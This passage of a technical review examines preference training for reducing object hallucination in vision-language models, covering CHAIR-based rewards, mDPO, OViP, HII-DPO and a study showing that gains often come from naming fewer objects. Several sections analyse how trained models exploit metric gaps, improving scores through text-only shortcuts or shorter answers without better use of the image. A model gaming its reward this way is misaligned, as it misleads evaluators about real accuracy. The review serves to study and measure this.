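The risk is that the model learns the metric's gaps along with its purpose. The detector knows only COCO's 80 kinds of object, so an invented lamp costs nothing. If the detector misses a real cup, mentioning the cup looks like a hallucination. The formula also discourages detail. If a share $h$ of the objects in an answer is false, adding one that is present with probability $p$ lowers the expected CHAIRi only when

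$$1 - p < h$$

If one of the ten objects in an answer is false, adding another helps only if it is more than 90% likely to be real. If none are false, no addition can help. Two error-free answers get the same value even if one is more detailed, so the filter removes the pair and the model isn't trained to prefer the more detailed answer.

A better score on the same metric shows that the optimisation worked, but it's weak evidence that the model became more truthful in general. Compagnoni and colleagues tested on two sets that use COCO's objects and on AMBER, which has its own images and annotations:

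| Test, share of descriptions with a false object | LLaVA-1.5 7B | With CHAIR-DPO | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench (COCO objects) | 47.4% | 8.6% | 82% |
| CHAIR on COCO images | 50.6% | 14.4% | 72% |
| AMBER | 35.0% | 14.7% | 58% |

The fall is smallest on the test least like the reward but still large, so the model learned more than the quirks of the COCO list. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.7% to 46.6%. These figures are for the weakest KL penalty that Compagnoni and colleagues tried ($\beta = 0.2$). With a stronger penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), 18.4% of descriptions had a false object and coverage was 48.7%. Removing the tied pairs also lowered coverage in every run, as expected if the model mostly learns from the remaining pairs what to leave out.

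One example from Compagnoni and colleagues shows both effects. LLaVA-1.5's description of a woman painting a wall wrongly included two other people and a chair. It also mentioned a couch, which they do not list among the errors. After training, the description no longer mentioned the other people, the chair or the couch, and it added that the woman was wearing glasses. That was correct, but glasses are not among COCO's 80 objects, so the reward would not have penalised the model for inventing them.

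The effect on general ability depended on the model. LLaVA-1.5 7B held steady or improved on most tests. LLaVA-MORE-8B, a newer model of the same design, fell from 39.4% to 36.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, and from 61.8% to 59.0% on questions about diagrams. Compagnoni and colleagues consider this decline acceptable in exchange for fewer hallucinations.

### Finding and rewriting the errors

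Several methods use models to do the work of RLHF-V's annotators, who found false passages and replaced them. *RLAIF-V* describes two from 2024. In HSA-DPO, GPT-4 and GPT-4V marked the hallucinations in 6,000 image descriptions, which were then used to train a detector with 40 billion parameters. A second model, with 34 billion parameters, rewrites the sentences that the detector flags, and the old and new versions form a pair. In FGAIF, ChatGPT splits answers into parts and sorts them by whether they concern an object's existence, an attribute or a relation. LLaVA-1.5 13B then provides the feedback used to score each answer. Because the errors are sorted, invented objects can be penalised separately from wrong colours. Yu, Zhang and colleagues object that both methods depend on commercial models and deal only with image descriptions.

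SENTINEL (2025) intervenes at the first false sentence. It samples several possible next sentences, checks the objects they mention with two detectors, and pairs a sentence that passes with one that fails. Both continue the same text, so the pair isolates the point where the description goes wrong. Stopping an early error should also prevent later ones that build on it.

*Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced topic-level preference rewriting, which combines claim checking with rewriting. The model writes several answers, splits them into small units, and groups the units about the same topic and the same part of the image. To get more versions of each unit, it turns the unit into an open question, such as what time a clock shows, and answers it repeatedly. A labeller, which can be the model itself, is asked whether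 each version is true, and the version's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The model then rewrites one of the original answers twice, once with the highest-scoring version of each topic and once with the lowest.

This avoids the main weakness of counting errors, because both answers cover the same topics and neither can be preferred for leaving some out. However, it may work better for wrong details than for invented objects. If a description mentions a fork that isn't there and the model generates a question about the fork's colour, every version of the answer will include the fork, so even the best one will be false.

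He and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucinations on Object HalBench by 93% in the best case and outperformed earlier methods by about 20% on average. It also needed less data than every other method they compared except RLHF-V, which uses human corrections. People who correct exact errors still seem to provide more information per example than any of the automatic methods in that comparison.

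They then made the rejected answers gradually harder by choosing false versions that the labeller found more plausible. Harder pairs should teach the model more, but the labeller is also more likely to mislabel them. An experiment by Qiu and colleagues may show both effects. They sorted the BPO pairs into four groups by difficulty and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on each group separately. When they measured difficulty with CLIP, training on the hardest group gave the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench (41.3%) and training on the easiest gave the highest (52.7%). When they used LLaVA-1.5's own probabilities instead, the second-hardest group did best, with 42.3% against 46.7% for the hardest. Mislabelled pairs could explain why the hardest group did worse, but with only one run per group, the difference might be chance.

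### Results on shared tests

The table shows the share of descriptions with a false object before and after training, and coverage where available. Qiu and colleagues trained the models on VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF data, tested the BPO model that its developers had released, and quoted the result for CLIP-DPO. Zou and colleagues measured the smaller RLAIF-V model. The CHAIR-DPO figures and the AMBER figures for HA-DPO and POVID are from Compagnoni and colleagues, and the rest are from Yu, Zhang and colleagues.

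| Method or data | Base model | Source of the label | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V | 40.4% → 27.1% | – | – |
| VLFeedback, 10,000 pairs | LLaVA-1.5 7B | GPT-4V | 54.7% → 49.0% | 36.4% → 34.5% | 51.0% → 55.1% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 10,000 pairs | LLaVA-1.5 7B | People | 54.7% → 58.3% | 36.4% → 33.7% | 51.0% → 50.8% |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.7% → 13.7% | 40.4% → 16.5% | 50.1% → 50.3% |
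| RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | The model itself | 19.4% → 4.5% | – | – |
| CLIP-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Image-text similarity | – | 36.4% → 16.6% | 51.0% → 47.8% |
| HA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Edited answers | 54.5% → 39.9% | 35.0% → 30.9% | 51.7% → 49.8% |
| POVID | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Inserted errors | 54.5% → 48.1% | 35.0% → 34.3% | 51.7% → 51.3% |
| BPO data | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Inserted errors, weakened image | 54.7% → 43.3% | 36.4% → 35.7% | 51.0% → 58.4% |
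| CHAIR-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object detector and CHAIRi | 47.4% → 8.6% | 35.0% → 14.7% | 51.7% → 46.6% |

The starting rates for LLaVA-1.5 7B differ by up to seven points between studies, so comparing the changes within each row is more reliable than comparing final rates. RLAIF-V, CLIP-DPO and CHAIR-DPO all cut the rate on AMBER by between 54% and 59%. Of the three, only RLAIF-V did so without losing coverage.

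Some published figures conflict. For HA-DPO on AMBER, Compagnoni and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 30.9% and a coverage of 49.8%, whereas Qiu and colleagues report 19.7% and 33.6%. HA-DPO brings a small improvement with little loss of detail according to the first pair of figures, but according to the second, the model hallucinates less because it says much less. The figures may come from different versions or prompts. A paper that quotes only the hallucination rate could make HA-DPO look good or mediocre, depending on which figure it uses.

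Adding HA-DPO's pairs or RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's labels reduced hallucinations further. In that experiment, human data was still useful alongside AI feedback, even though the humans had corrected other models' mistakes.

Most of these results are for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, and preference training seems to do less for newer models. Zou and colleagues applied plain DPO to LLaVA-1.5 and to Qwen2.5-VL, an open 2025 model. The share of AMBER descriptions with a false object fell from 40.4% to 34.5% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 21.1% to 20.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Their own method, which also trains on strengthened and weakened versions of the image, lowered the share to 14.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and 19.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. A lack of errors to fix can't fully explain Qwen2.5-VL's smaller gains, because it still put a false object in 40.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions before training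 and in 35.8% afterwards. The preference pairs may have suited the older model's mistakes better, and a fairer test would repeat RLAIF-V's full procedure on Qwen2.5-VL's own answers.

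## Can preference training succeed without the model using the image?

Preference training can lower a model's hallucination rate without making it use the image any better. The DPO loss compares two answers to the same image, so a model can lower the loss by learning which wording tends to be preferred. Since 2024, several methods have made the image part of the comparison. Most of them reduce hallucination further, but their tests rarely establish that the model uses the image better.

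### How the image drops out of the loss

Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor $e^{g(q,y)}$ that depends on the question $q$ and the answer but not on the image $v$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid v, q) = \frac{1}{Z(v,q)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid v, q)\, e^{g(q,y)}$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the normalising constant $Z$ cancels between the two answers in a pair, and the loss becomes

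$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(q, y_w) - \beta\, g(q, y_l)\big)$$

The image no longer appears in this loss. If the answer people preferred can be predicted from the text alone, training can keep lowering the loss by changing $g$. The model still receives the image but uses it no better than the reference model did.

Preference training can reduce the share of a model's object mentions that are false without teaching it to recognise the object. For example, in a photograph of a dinner without a fork, "a plate of broccoli" is preferred to "a plate of broccoli and a fork". If training lowers the log-odds of mentioning a fork by 2 in every dinner photograph, the loss on this pair with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Suppose half the photographs contain a fork, and before training the model mentioned one in 90% of those and 30% of the rest. These invented rates would fall to 55% and 5%,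 and the share of fork mentions that are false would fall from 25% to 9%.

A second photograph that does contain a fork, with the labels reversed, would expose the shortcut. The same change would raise the loss on that pair to 0.80, and the average loss over the two pairs would rise slightly. But people who rank or correct answers to one image at a time produce such pairs only by chance.

### Training with the images removed

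Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *mDPO*. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images scored about as well on MMHal-Bench as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

The comparison is striking, but ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the version without images had little improvement to match. The images added no measurable benefit in that run, but they might with a dataset that improves the model more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also found that adding more preference pairs did not improve ordinary DPO, which would be expected if the pairs taught the model little about images.

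In *OViP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the loss instead. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of answers, on pairs of images, or on both, and combined five hallucination tests into an index on which the untrained model scores zero. The model scored 4.32 when trained on both kinds of pair, 4.23 on image pairs alone and −2.29 on answer pairs alone. When they started from a model already trained with DPO, the scores were 7.94, 7.71 and 4.56, respectively. In both experiments, adding answer pairs to image pairs barely raised the score. This supports the diagnosis in *mDPO*, although it isn't the same experiment.

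### One answer with two images

To make the image matter, mDPO adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes. Let $h_\theta(v, y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ to image $v$. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(v, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(v', y_w)\big)$$

where $v'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image. Suppose the answer mentions broccoli and the crop contains only tablecloth. A change that depends on text alone adds the same $g$ to both terms, so it cancels and leaves only the two images' normalising constants. If training raises the answer's log-probability by 2 with the full photograph and lowers it by 3 with the crop, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

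A third loss, the anchor, is $-\log \sigma(\beta\, h_\theta(v, y_w))$. DPO can widen the gap between two answers by making both less probable, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The anchor counteracts this by rewarding an increase in the preferred answer's probability.

The table compares mDPO with ordinary DPO on the same 10,000 pairs. All the rates are at the response level, and lower is better except for coverage.

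| Model and training | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| + DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| + mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| + DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| + mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

For LLaVA-1.5, mDPO cut the AMBER hallucination rate by ten points and left coverage about where it was before training, so the model did not improve by naming fewer objects. Bunny's hallucination rate fell much further, but its coverage also fell by eight points.

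On MMHal-Bench, about half of Bunny's gain over ordinary DPO came from the 12 questions that contain a false assumption about the image. Its average score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17, while its score on questions about attributes fell slightly. A model needs the image to know that an assumption is false, but one that had only become more willing to contradict the user would also score well on these questions.

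The choice of altered image $v'$ affects how often the trained model hallucinates. After training with an unrelated random image as $v'$, Bunny put a false object in 40.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 27.0% for small crops and 33.7% for crops of 20% to 50%. The model can reject an unrelated image, such as a beach in place of a kitchen, without checking any particular object.

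Removing one loss at a time suggests that the image pairs matter most. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 40.3% without the image pairs and 34.3% without the anchor. Liu, Wang and colleagues, however, found that adding the anchor to their own losses increased hallucination and weakened general ability.

Other methods compare the answer's probability with and without an image. The useful quantity is

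$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v, q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}$$

If a model gives "fork" a probability of 30% both with and without the photograph, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the image has contributed nothing. If the photograph raises the probability of "broccoli" from 5% to 90%, the logarithm is 2.9. V-DPO (2024), short for vision-guided DPO, builds this kind of visual guidance into its objective. It also creates contrasting images by replacing an element of an answer and editing the picture to match, such as changing broccoli to carrots.

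OViP generates its contrasting images from the model's own mistakes. A language model lists the differences between a good answer and a bad one, and an image generator draws what the bad answer describes. If the model has invented a fork, the generated picture contains one, and training makes the correct answer less probable for that picture. The OViP loss also includes the answer's probability without an image, but in the printed formula this part cancels because its two coefficients are equal, which leaves the same image loss as in mDPO. Training with generated pictures scored 10.88 on the combined index, compared with 9.76 for random crops, a modest gain given that it requires running an image generator during training.

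### Hiding the object a model expects

LPOI (2025) hides one important object in an image, whereas a random crop removes objects indiscriminately. It then restores the object in stages and trains the model to rank the resulting images. For a caption about a dog with a frisbee, the model should rank the photograph with the whole frisbee first, the one with half the frisbee second and the one with no frisbee last.

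In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) choose objects that the model is likely to invent. A detector finds the COCO objects in an image, and a program masks one repeatedly until the detector can no longer find it. The model being trained then describes the masked image ten times. If it names the masked object in at least five descriptions, the image goes into the training set.

The preference pairs consist of two continuations of the same text about the masked image. For a bathroom with the sink hidden, the pair might be:

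- preferred: "A mirror hangs on the wall."
- rejected: "A mirror hangs above the sink."

On LLaVA-1.5 7B, HII-DPO reduced the share of descriptions with a false object from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 13.5% on AMBER. SENTINEL, which also compares single sentences but leaves the images unedited, had already reached 5.5% and 14.6%. Masking at random, instead of choosing objects the model tends to invent, gave higher rates of 9.3% and 15.8%.

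HII-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss, however, and both sentences in a pair are about the same masked image. The model is never trained on the original bathroom image with the preference reversed, so it could reduce the loss by mentioning sinks less often, regardless of the image. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their training can work either by strengthening the visual evidence or by weakening the expectation that a bathroom has a sink. Coverage would help distinguish the two, but they don't report it in their AMBER results.

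### Rewarding the use of a caption

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, give the model an accurate description of the image as extra text and measure how much this strengthens its preference for the true answer. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference $\beta h_\theta(y_w) - \beta h_\theta(y_l)$ with the description, and $\Delta(x')$ the same difference without it. Their measure is

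$$\mathrm{CPG} = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x')$$

If the description raises the difference from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is 0.3. After ordinary DPO, most gains were close to zero. Context-calibrated DPO adds the loss $-\log \sigma(\mathrm{CPG})$ to increase them. It also applies ordinary DPO to the version without the description, which stops the model from increasing the gain merely by doing worse on that version.

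A gain near zero does not prove that a model ignores the image, because both versions include the image. If the model had already detected from the image that there was no fork, a description with that information would add nothing.

Adding the new loss to the same training reduced hallucination only slightly. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 2.5% to 1.6% on Object HalBench and from 17.5% to 16.1% on AMBER. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, it fell from 5.9% to 4.8% on Object HalBench and from 14.9% to 13.8% on AMBER. Object HalBench has 300 descriptions, so a change of about one point is about three descriptions. Ko and colleagues claim a 60% reduction in the share of object mentions that are false for Qwen2-VL-2B, but a fall from 1.6% to 1.0% is a 38% reduction.

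The most relevant experiment by Ko and colleagues removes the image and keeps the description. Training against this version gave the same 1.6% on Object HalBench but 18.2% on AMBER, slightly worse than without any calibration. A version with a noisy image gave 18.1% on AMBER. Contrasting the images did not help on AMBER in these experiments. Ko and colleagues suggest that removing the image takes away the evidence both answers depend on. Calibration also improved text-only language models on an instruction-following test, so some of its benefit may be unrelated to vision.

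### Answers the model would not have written

DPO can also fail when the preferred answer is off-policy, because the tie to the reference model makes such an answer hard to learn. Besides their limit argument from the KL penalty, Yang, Luo and colleagues give a more practical reason. The size of DPO's update on each pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y_l) - \beta h_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

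which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to its starting point. Suppose the model's usual answers have log-probabilities near −40 and a corrected answer starts at −90. If early training raises the corrected answer to −60 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the update shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. DPO now treats the pair as nearly learned, yet the corrected answer is still about 500 million times less likely than a usual one.

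Yang, Luo and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO alone barely changed the probability that LLaVA-1.5 gave these answers. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, combines SFT and DPO as described earlier, with the SFT model as the new reference. The 7-billion-parameter model's average KL divergence from the original model was 0.039 per token after DPO alone and 0.371 after OPA-DPO.

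Most of that movement came from the SFT step, which alone produced a divergence of 0.276. The later DPO step moved the model only 0.025 from its new reference but halved its hallucination rate on AMBER. SFT seems to help by bringing the model to a point where DPO's small changes affect what it writes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues make a related argument about the rejected answers. DPO reweights the reference model's probabilities, so the false objects a model mentions most often can remain the most probable if the training pairs never include them. In their example, the hallucinated words were still the most probable after off-policy training, but not after training on the model's own answers.

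They conclude that off-policy training cannot directly suppress a model's own hallucinations. But training on the RLHF-V corrections nearly halved LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench, even though other models had written the answers. Off-policy pairs can work when models share mistakes, but they are inefficient at correcting mistakes the models don't share.

OViP keeps the data on-policy throughout. At each step, the current model writes 16 answers to a question, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. Pairs whose scores differ enough are used for training. This online version scored at least four points higher on the combined index than training on answers collected beforehand, with or without image pairs. Fixed data also became less useful in a second pass, because the model no longer made the mistakes it contained.

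On-policy data does not by itself make a model use the image. If a model often mentions forks that aren't in the image, many of its rejected answers will contain the word "fork", and it can learn to avoid the word without using the image.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also retested earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the table, F1 combines coverage with the share of object mentions that are true, and the last column is the sum of the accuracy changes on four tests of general ability. GRPO and the model in the last OViP row were trained with two passes over the data.

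| Training | Object HalBench, response level | Object HalBench F1 | AMBER coverage | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 72.4 | 50.0% | – |
| DPO | 26.6% | 72.0 | 48.9% | −3.9 |
| mDPO | 25.5% | 73.9 | 48.6% | −3.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 9.4% | 69.8 | 49.8% | −6.7 |
| OPA-DPO | 6.4% | 63.3 | 45.2% | −11.8 |
| GRPO | 35.0% | 73.8 | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| OViP | 33.2% | 73.5 | 51.1% | +0.9 |
| OViP, two passes | 29.5% | 74.2 | 51.6% | −1.0 |

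With OPA-DPO, the fewest descriptions contain a false object, but F1 is also the lowest because the model names fewer real objects. OViP removes fewer false objects but keeps the real ones. GRPO, which has no image loss, comes close to OViP on the first three measures, so online training probably accounts for much of OViP's advantage.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained DPO and mDPO on the same data, and their results weaken the case for image pairs. On Object HalBench, the image pairs lowered the hallucination rate by only 1.1 points, compared with 13.3 in the original mDPO study. That study used VLFeedback, whose answers came from many models. With preference pairs better suited to the model, ordinary DPO achieved most of the reduction without image pairs.

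Image pairs can also help for reasons other than closer attention to the picture. OPA-DPO pairs each image with a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. When Yang, Luo and colleagues removed the loss on these pairs from the 7-billion-parameter version, the AMBER hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 15.4% and coverage from 47.9% to 50.7%. The share of descriptions that got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence rose from 0.6% to 15.7%, so the pairs had helped partly by keeping the model from repeating itself.

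### Testing with edited pictures

The clearest evidence that a model uses the image would come from changing the picture while keeping the question the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues built the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH) for this purpose. It contains about 800 COCO images, each with a masked object that LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen models all tended to name anyway. Each model answers whether the object is visible and, separately, describes the image in detail. Both columns for each model size show how often the model claims the hidden object is present, so lower is better.

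| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, yes-or-no | 7B, description | 13B, yes-or-no | 13B, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 68.6% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Re-Align | 49.9% | 49.0% | 39.4% | 51.1% |
| HSA-DPO | – | – | 45.3% | 28.2% |
| SENTINEL | 38.3% | 38.8% | 56.8% | 36.5% |
| HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

Re-Align (2025) works like mDPO but retrieves a similar image to serve as the wrong one in each pair. If training with image pairs taught models to use the image, Re-Align and mDPO should do well in this comparison. They did reduce errors in descriptions, but less than SENTINEL and HSA-DPO, which don't use image pairs. On yes-or-no questions, they hardly helped the smaller model, though Re-Align did best of all the methods on the larger one. The methods also differ in their training data, so the results don't isolate the effect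 of the image pairs.

HII-DPO's lead comes partly from training with the same kind of mask used in the test, though on different photographs. It may have learned to leave out the object a scene usually contains when the image has a dark patch. In one example, the original LLaVA-1.5 described a bench, a tree and a person in a park. After training, the model described a tree trunk surrounded by black.

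MOH also tests only the masked images. A model that never mentioned sinks would score perfectly on images where the sink is masked, just as a model that always answered "no" would score perfectly on the questions. To show that a model uses the image, the benchmark would need to test the originals too. A better measure would be the share of originals in which the model names the object minus the share of masked copies in which it does. In the invented fork example, the text-only change lowered the hallucination rate but also reduced this difference from 60 to 50 percentage points.

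Results on some general tests give further reason to doubt image pairs. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, mDPO lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 58.2% to 47.3%, and Re-Align lowered it to 48.0%. Reading a sign requires the image, so training meant to increase the image's influence should not cause such a loss. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If $v'$ is a kitchen with the sink masked, most of the correct answer is still true of it. Making the whole answer less likely given $v'$ therefore also penalises accurate mentions of the stove and the window, and the model becomes brief and cautious. Liu, Wang and colleagues found milder losses for mDPO, which suggests that the data and training settings matter too.

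The same trade-off appeared when Yang, Guo and colleagues added pairs of original and masked images to SENTINEL's training. The model then mentioned the hidden object in 8.6% of descriptions, down from 38.8%, and its hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 14.6% to 6.7%. Accuracy fell on all four general tests, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The drop in hallucination is large relative to the loss in accuracy, but without a coverage score it is unclear how much the model still describes.

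Newer models do much better when asked directly about the hidden object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered that it was visible in 3.6% of cases but named it in 47.0% of its descriptions. After HII-DPO, these rates fell to 2.2% and 17.4%. The model could already detect that the object was missing, so most of its false mentions came from not using that information when writing descriptions.

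## How much of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects?

Naming fewer objects accounts for more than half of the improvement on COCO photographs for the three models with the best evidence. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) compared preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B with the original model. Making the original stop writing earlier reproduced 58% to 86% of the trained versions' reduction in false object mentions. The rest of the improvement remained when the models were compared at equal coverage, and on AMBER one of the trained versions, RLAIF-V, kept most of its gain.

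### Why a shorter list looks more accurate

The response-level hallucination rate falls when descriptions mention fewer objects. If each mention has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a description with eight mentions has a 57% chance of containing at least one false object. With four mentions, the chance falls to 34%, even though the model is no better at recognising objects.

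Naming fewer objects lowers the false share of mentions only if the dropped mentions were false more often than the ones kept. This is common, because false objects tend to come late in a description. Suppose a hypothetical model names ten objects, and 5% of the first five and 25% of the last five are false, for an overall false share of 15%. If it stops after five, the false share falls to 5%, but the average number of real objects it names falls from 8.5 to 4.75.

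CHAIRi counts every mention, so repetition can also lower it. If a caption names a woman, a phone and an invented bench once each, a third of its mentions are false. A closing sentence that names the woman and the phone again lowers that to a fifth. In the COCO descriptions Lee examined, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated a category that the same description had already named. Lee therefore also reports the share of distinct categories that are false, which repetition doesn't change.

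### Comparing models at equal length

Researchers noticed the effect of length early. *HallE-Control* (2023) printed coverage and average length beside the CHAIR scores, and *Hal-Eval* (2024) found that every model it tested hallucinated more in long answers. In 2024, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, turned the observation into a method called LeHaCE. They gave 12 models 25 differently worded requests to describe the same 256 COCO images, then fitted a straight line for each model:

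$$\mathrm{rate}(\ell) = \beta\,\ell + \alpha$$

Here $\ell$ is the average number of words in the descriptions that one request produced, $\beta$ is the increase in the hallucination rate per extra word, and $\alpha$ is the line's intercept. For CHAIRi, the correlation between length and hallucination ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 across models. Wei and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request affects hallucination mainly by changing the length of the answer.

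The fitted lines allow models to be compared at any length, and the ranking can change with length. The line is $0.138\,\ell - 0.407$ for InstructBLIP and $0.054\,\ell + 6.135$ for the original LLaVA. At 20 words, 2.4% of InstructBLIP's object mentions are false, compared with 7.2% of LLaVA's. The lines cross at about 78 words. At the response level, InstructBLIP is better at 20 words (5.6% against 14.5%) and worse at 80 (37.5% against 32.0%). A test that let each model write at its usual length would mix these differences with differences in response length.

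LeHaCE fits a line for each model, so it needs results from several requests. Wei and colleagues found it more stable than plain averaging once they used four or five requests. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Holding length equal is the wrong control for that, because a model can write just as many words while naming fewer objects.

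### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee tested four public models that other groups had made from LLaVA-1.5 7B: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. Lee used the same prompt to ask each model for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images and the 1,004 AMBER images. Coverage on COCO is measured over the labelled categories.

| Model | False share of mentions, COCO | Coverage, COCO | Categories per description, COCO | Words per description, COCO | Coverage, AMBER |
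|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 | 51.8% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 | 50.0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77.6 | 46.6% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 | 45.1% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 83.5 | 49.8% |

RLAIF-V produced slightly longer descriptions than the original model but named one category fewer. Its coverage hardly fell on AMBER, which agrees with the earlier result from Zou and colleagues, but it fell 12 points on COCO. The share of distinct categories that were false fell from 26.4% to 7.4%. Combined with the number of categories, this implies that RLAIF-V dropped about one real category for every two false ones.

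An F1 score combines accuracy and coverage. By that measure, none of the four models improved significantly on COCO, and CSR got worse on a second set of 500 images. However, F1 gives missed objects a fixed weight relative to invented ones. Lee's main comparison doesn't need this weighting because it lowers the original model's coverage to match the trained model's.

A language model ends its answer by producing an end-of-text marker, which competes with ordinary words at every step. Lee added a constant $b$ to the marker's score. When the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), it then stops at the first step $t$ where

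$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \;\geq\; \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \ell_t(v)$$

with $\ell_t(v)$ the log-probability of token $v$. Suppose that after the third sentence the marker has a log-probability of −3.0 and the best next word −0.1. With $b = 2$ the model continues, and with $b = 3$ it stops. The text before that point is the same in either case, so one full description gives the result for every positive $b$. By raising $b$, Lee traced a curve of the original model's hallucination rate against its coverage.

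Let $H_0$ be the original model's hallucination rate, $H$ the trained model's rate, $R$ the trained model's coverage, and $S_0(R)$ the rate of the original model when it stops early enough to have coverage $R$. Lee defines

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H_0 - H, \qquad \Delta_S = S_0(R) - H, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

Papers usually report the raw gain $\Delta_{\text{raw}}$. The stopping-controlled gain $\Delta_S$ is the improvement that remains at equal coverage, and the stopping share $s$ is the fraction of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces.

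RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi on COCO from 14.39% to 3.39%, a raw gain of 11.00 points. The original model's CHAIRi is about 7.65% at RLAIF-V's coverage, which leaves a stopping-controlled gain of 4.26 points. The stopping share is therefore $1 - 4.26/11.00$, or 61%. To avoid fitting noise, Lee chose $b$ on half of the images and compared the models on the other half, then repeated this with different splits.

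| Model | Raw gain, first COCO set | Gain at equal coverage, first COCO set | Stopping share, first COCO set | Stopping share, second COCO set | Stopping share, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% | 74% | 103% |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 | – | – | – |

A share above 100% means the original model with early stopping did slightly better than the trained one. HA-DPO's raw gain on the first set is too small to calculate a meaningful share, and HA-DPO kept no measurable gain at equal coverage on any of the three image sets. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO kept a clear gain on all three. Their raw gains on the first COCO set are nearly equal, but RLAIF-V kept almost twice as much at equal coverage, a difference that ordinary hallucination rates don't show.

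When Lee matched the number of words instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced only 0% to 24% of the gain. At equal coverage, the trained models' descriptions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's. The trained models leave out objects as they go and write other text instead, so early stopping's share of the gain doesn't mean that preference training taught them to stop early.

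The original model can also do better than early stopping. When Lee asked it to describe the images briefly, its coverage on COCO was 79.0% and its CHAIRi was 11.5%, compared with a CHAIRi of 13.2% for early stopping at the same coverage. That difference could be chance, but a similar one on AMBER probably isn't. Taking the best of several such methods hardly changed the shares on COCO, but it raised RLAIF-V's share on AMBER from 20% to 31%.

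The study is a preprint that tested one base model from 2023, using greedy decoding and a single prompt asking for a description. Both sets of photographs come from COCO. A newer model that names doubtful objects less often might lose less coverage in preference training, or benefit less from it.

### What remained at equal coverage

An improvement that remains after the comparison could still come from better guesses about which words tend to be false. Lee tested this by replaying the original model's COCO descriptions, which contain 3,177 true object mentions and 534 false ones. For each mention, Lee measured how much preference training had changed the log-probability of the object's first token, both with the right photograph and with a different one.

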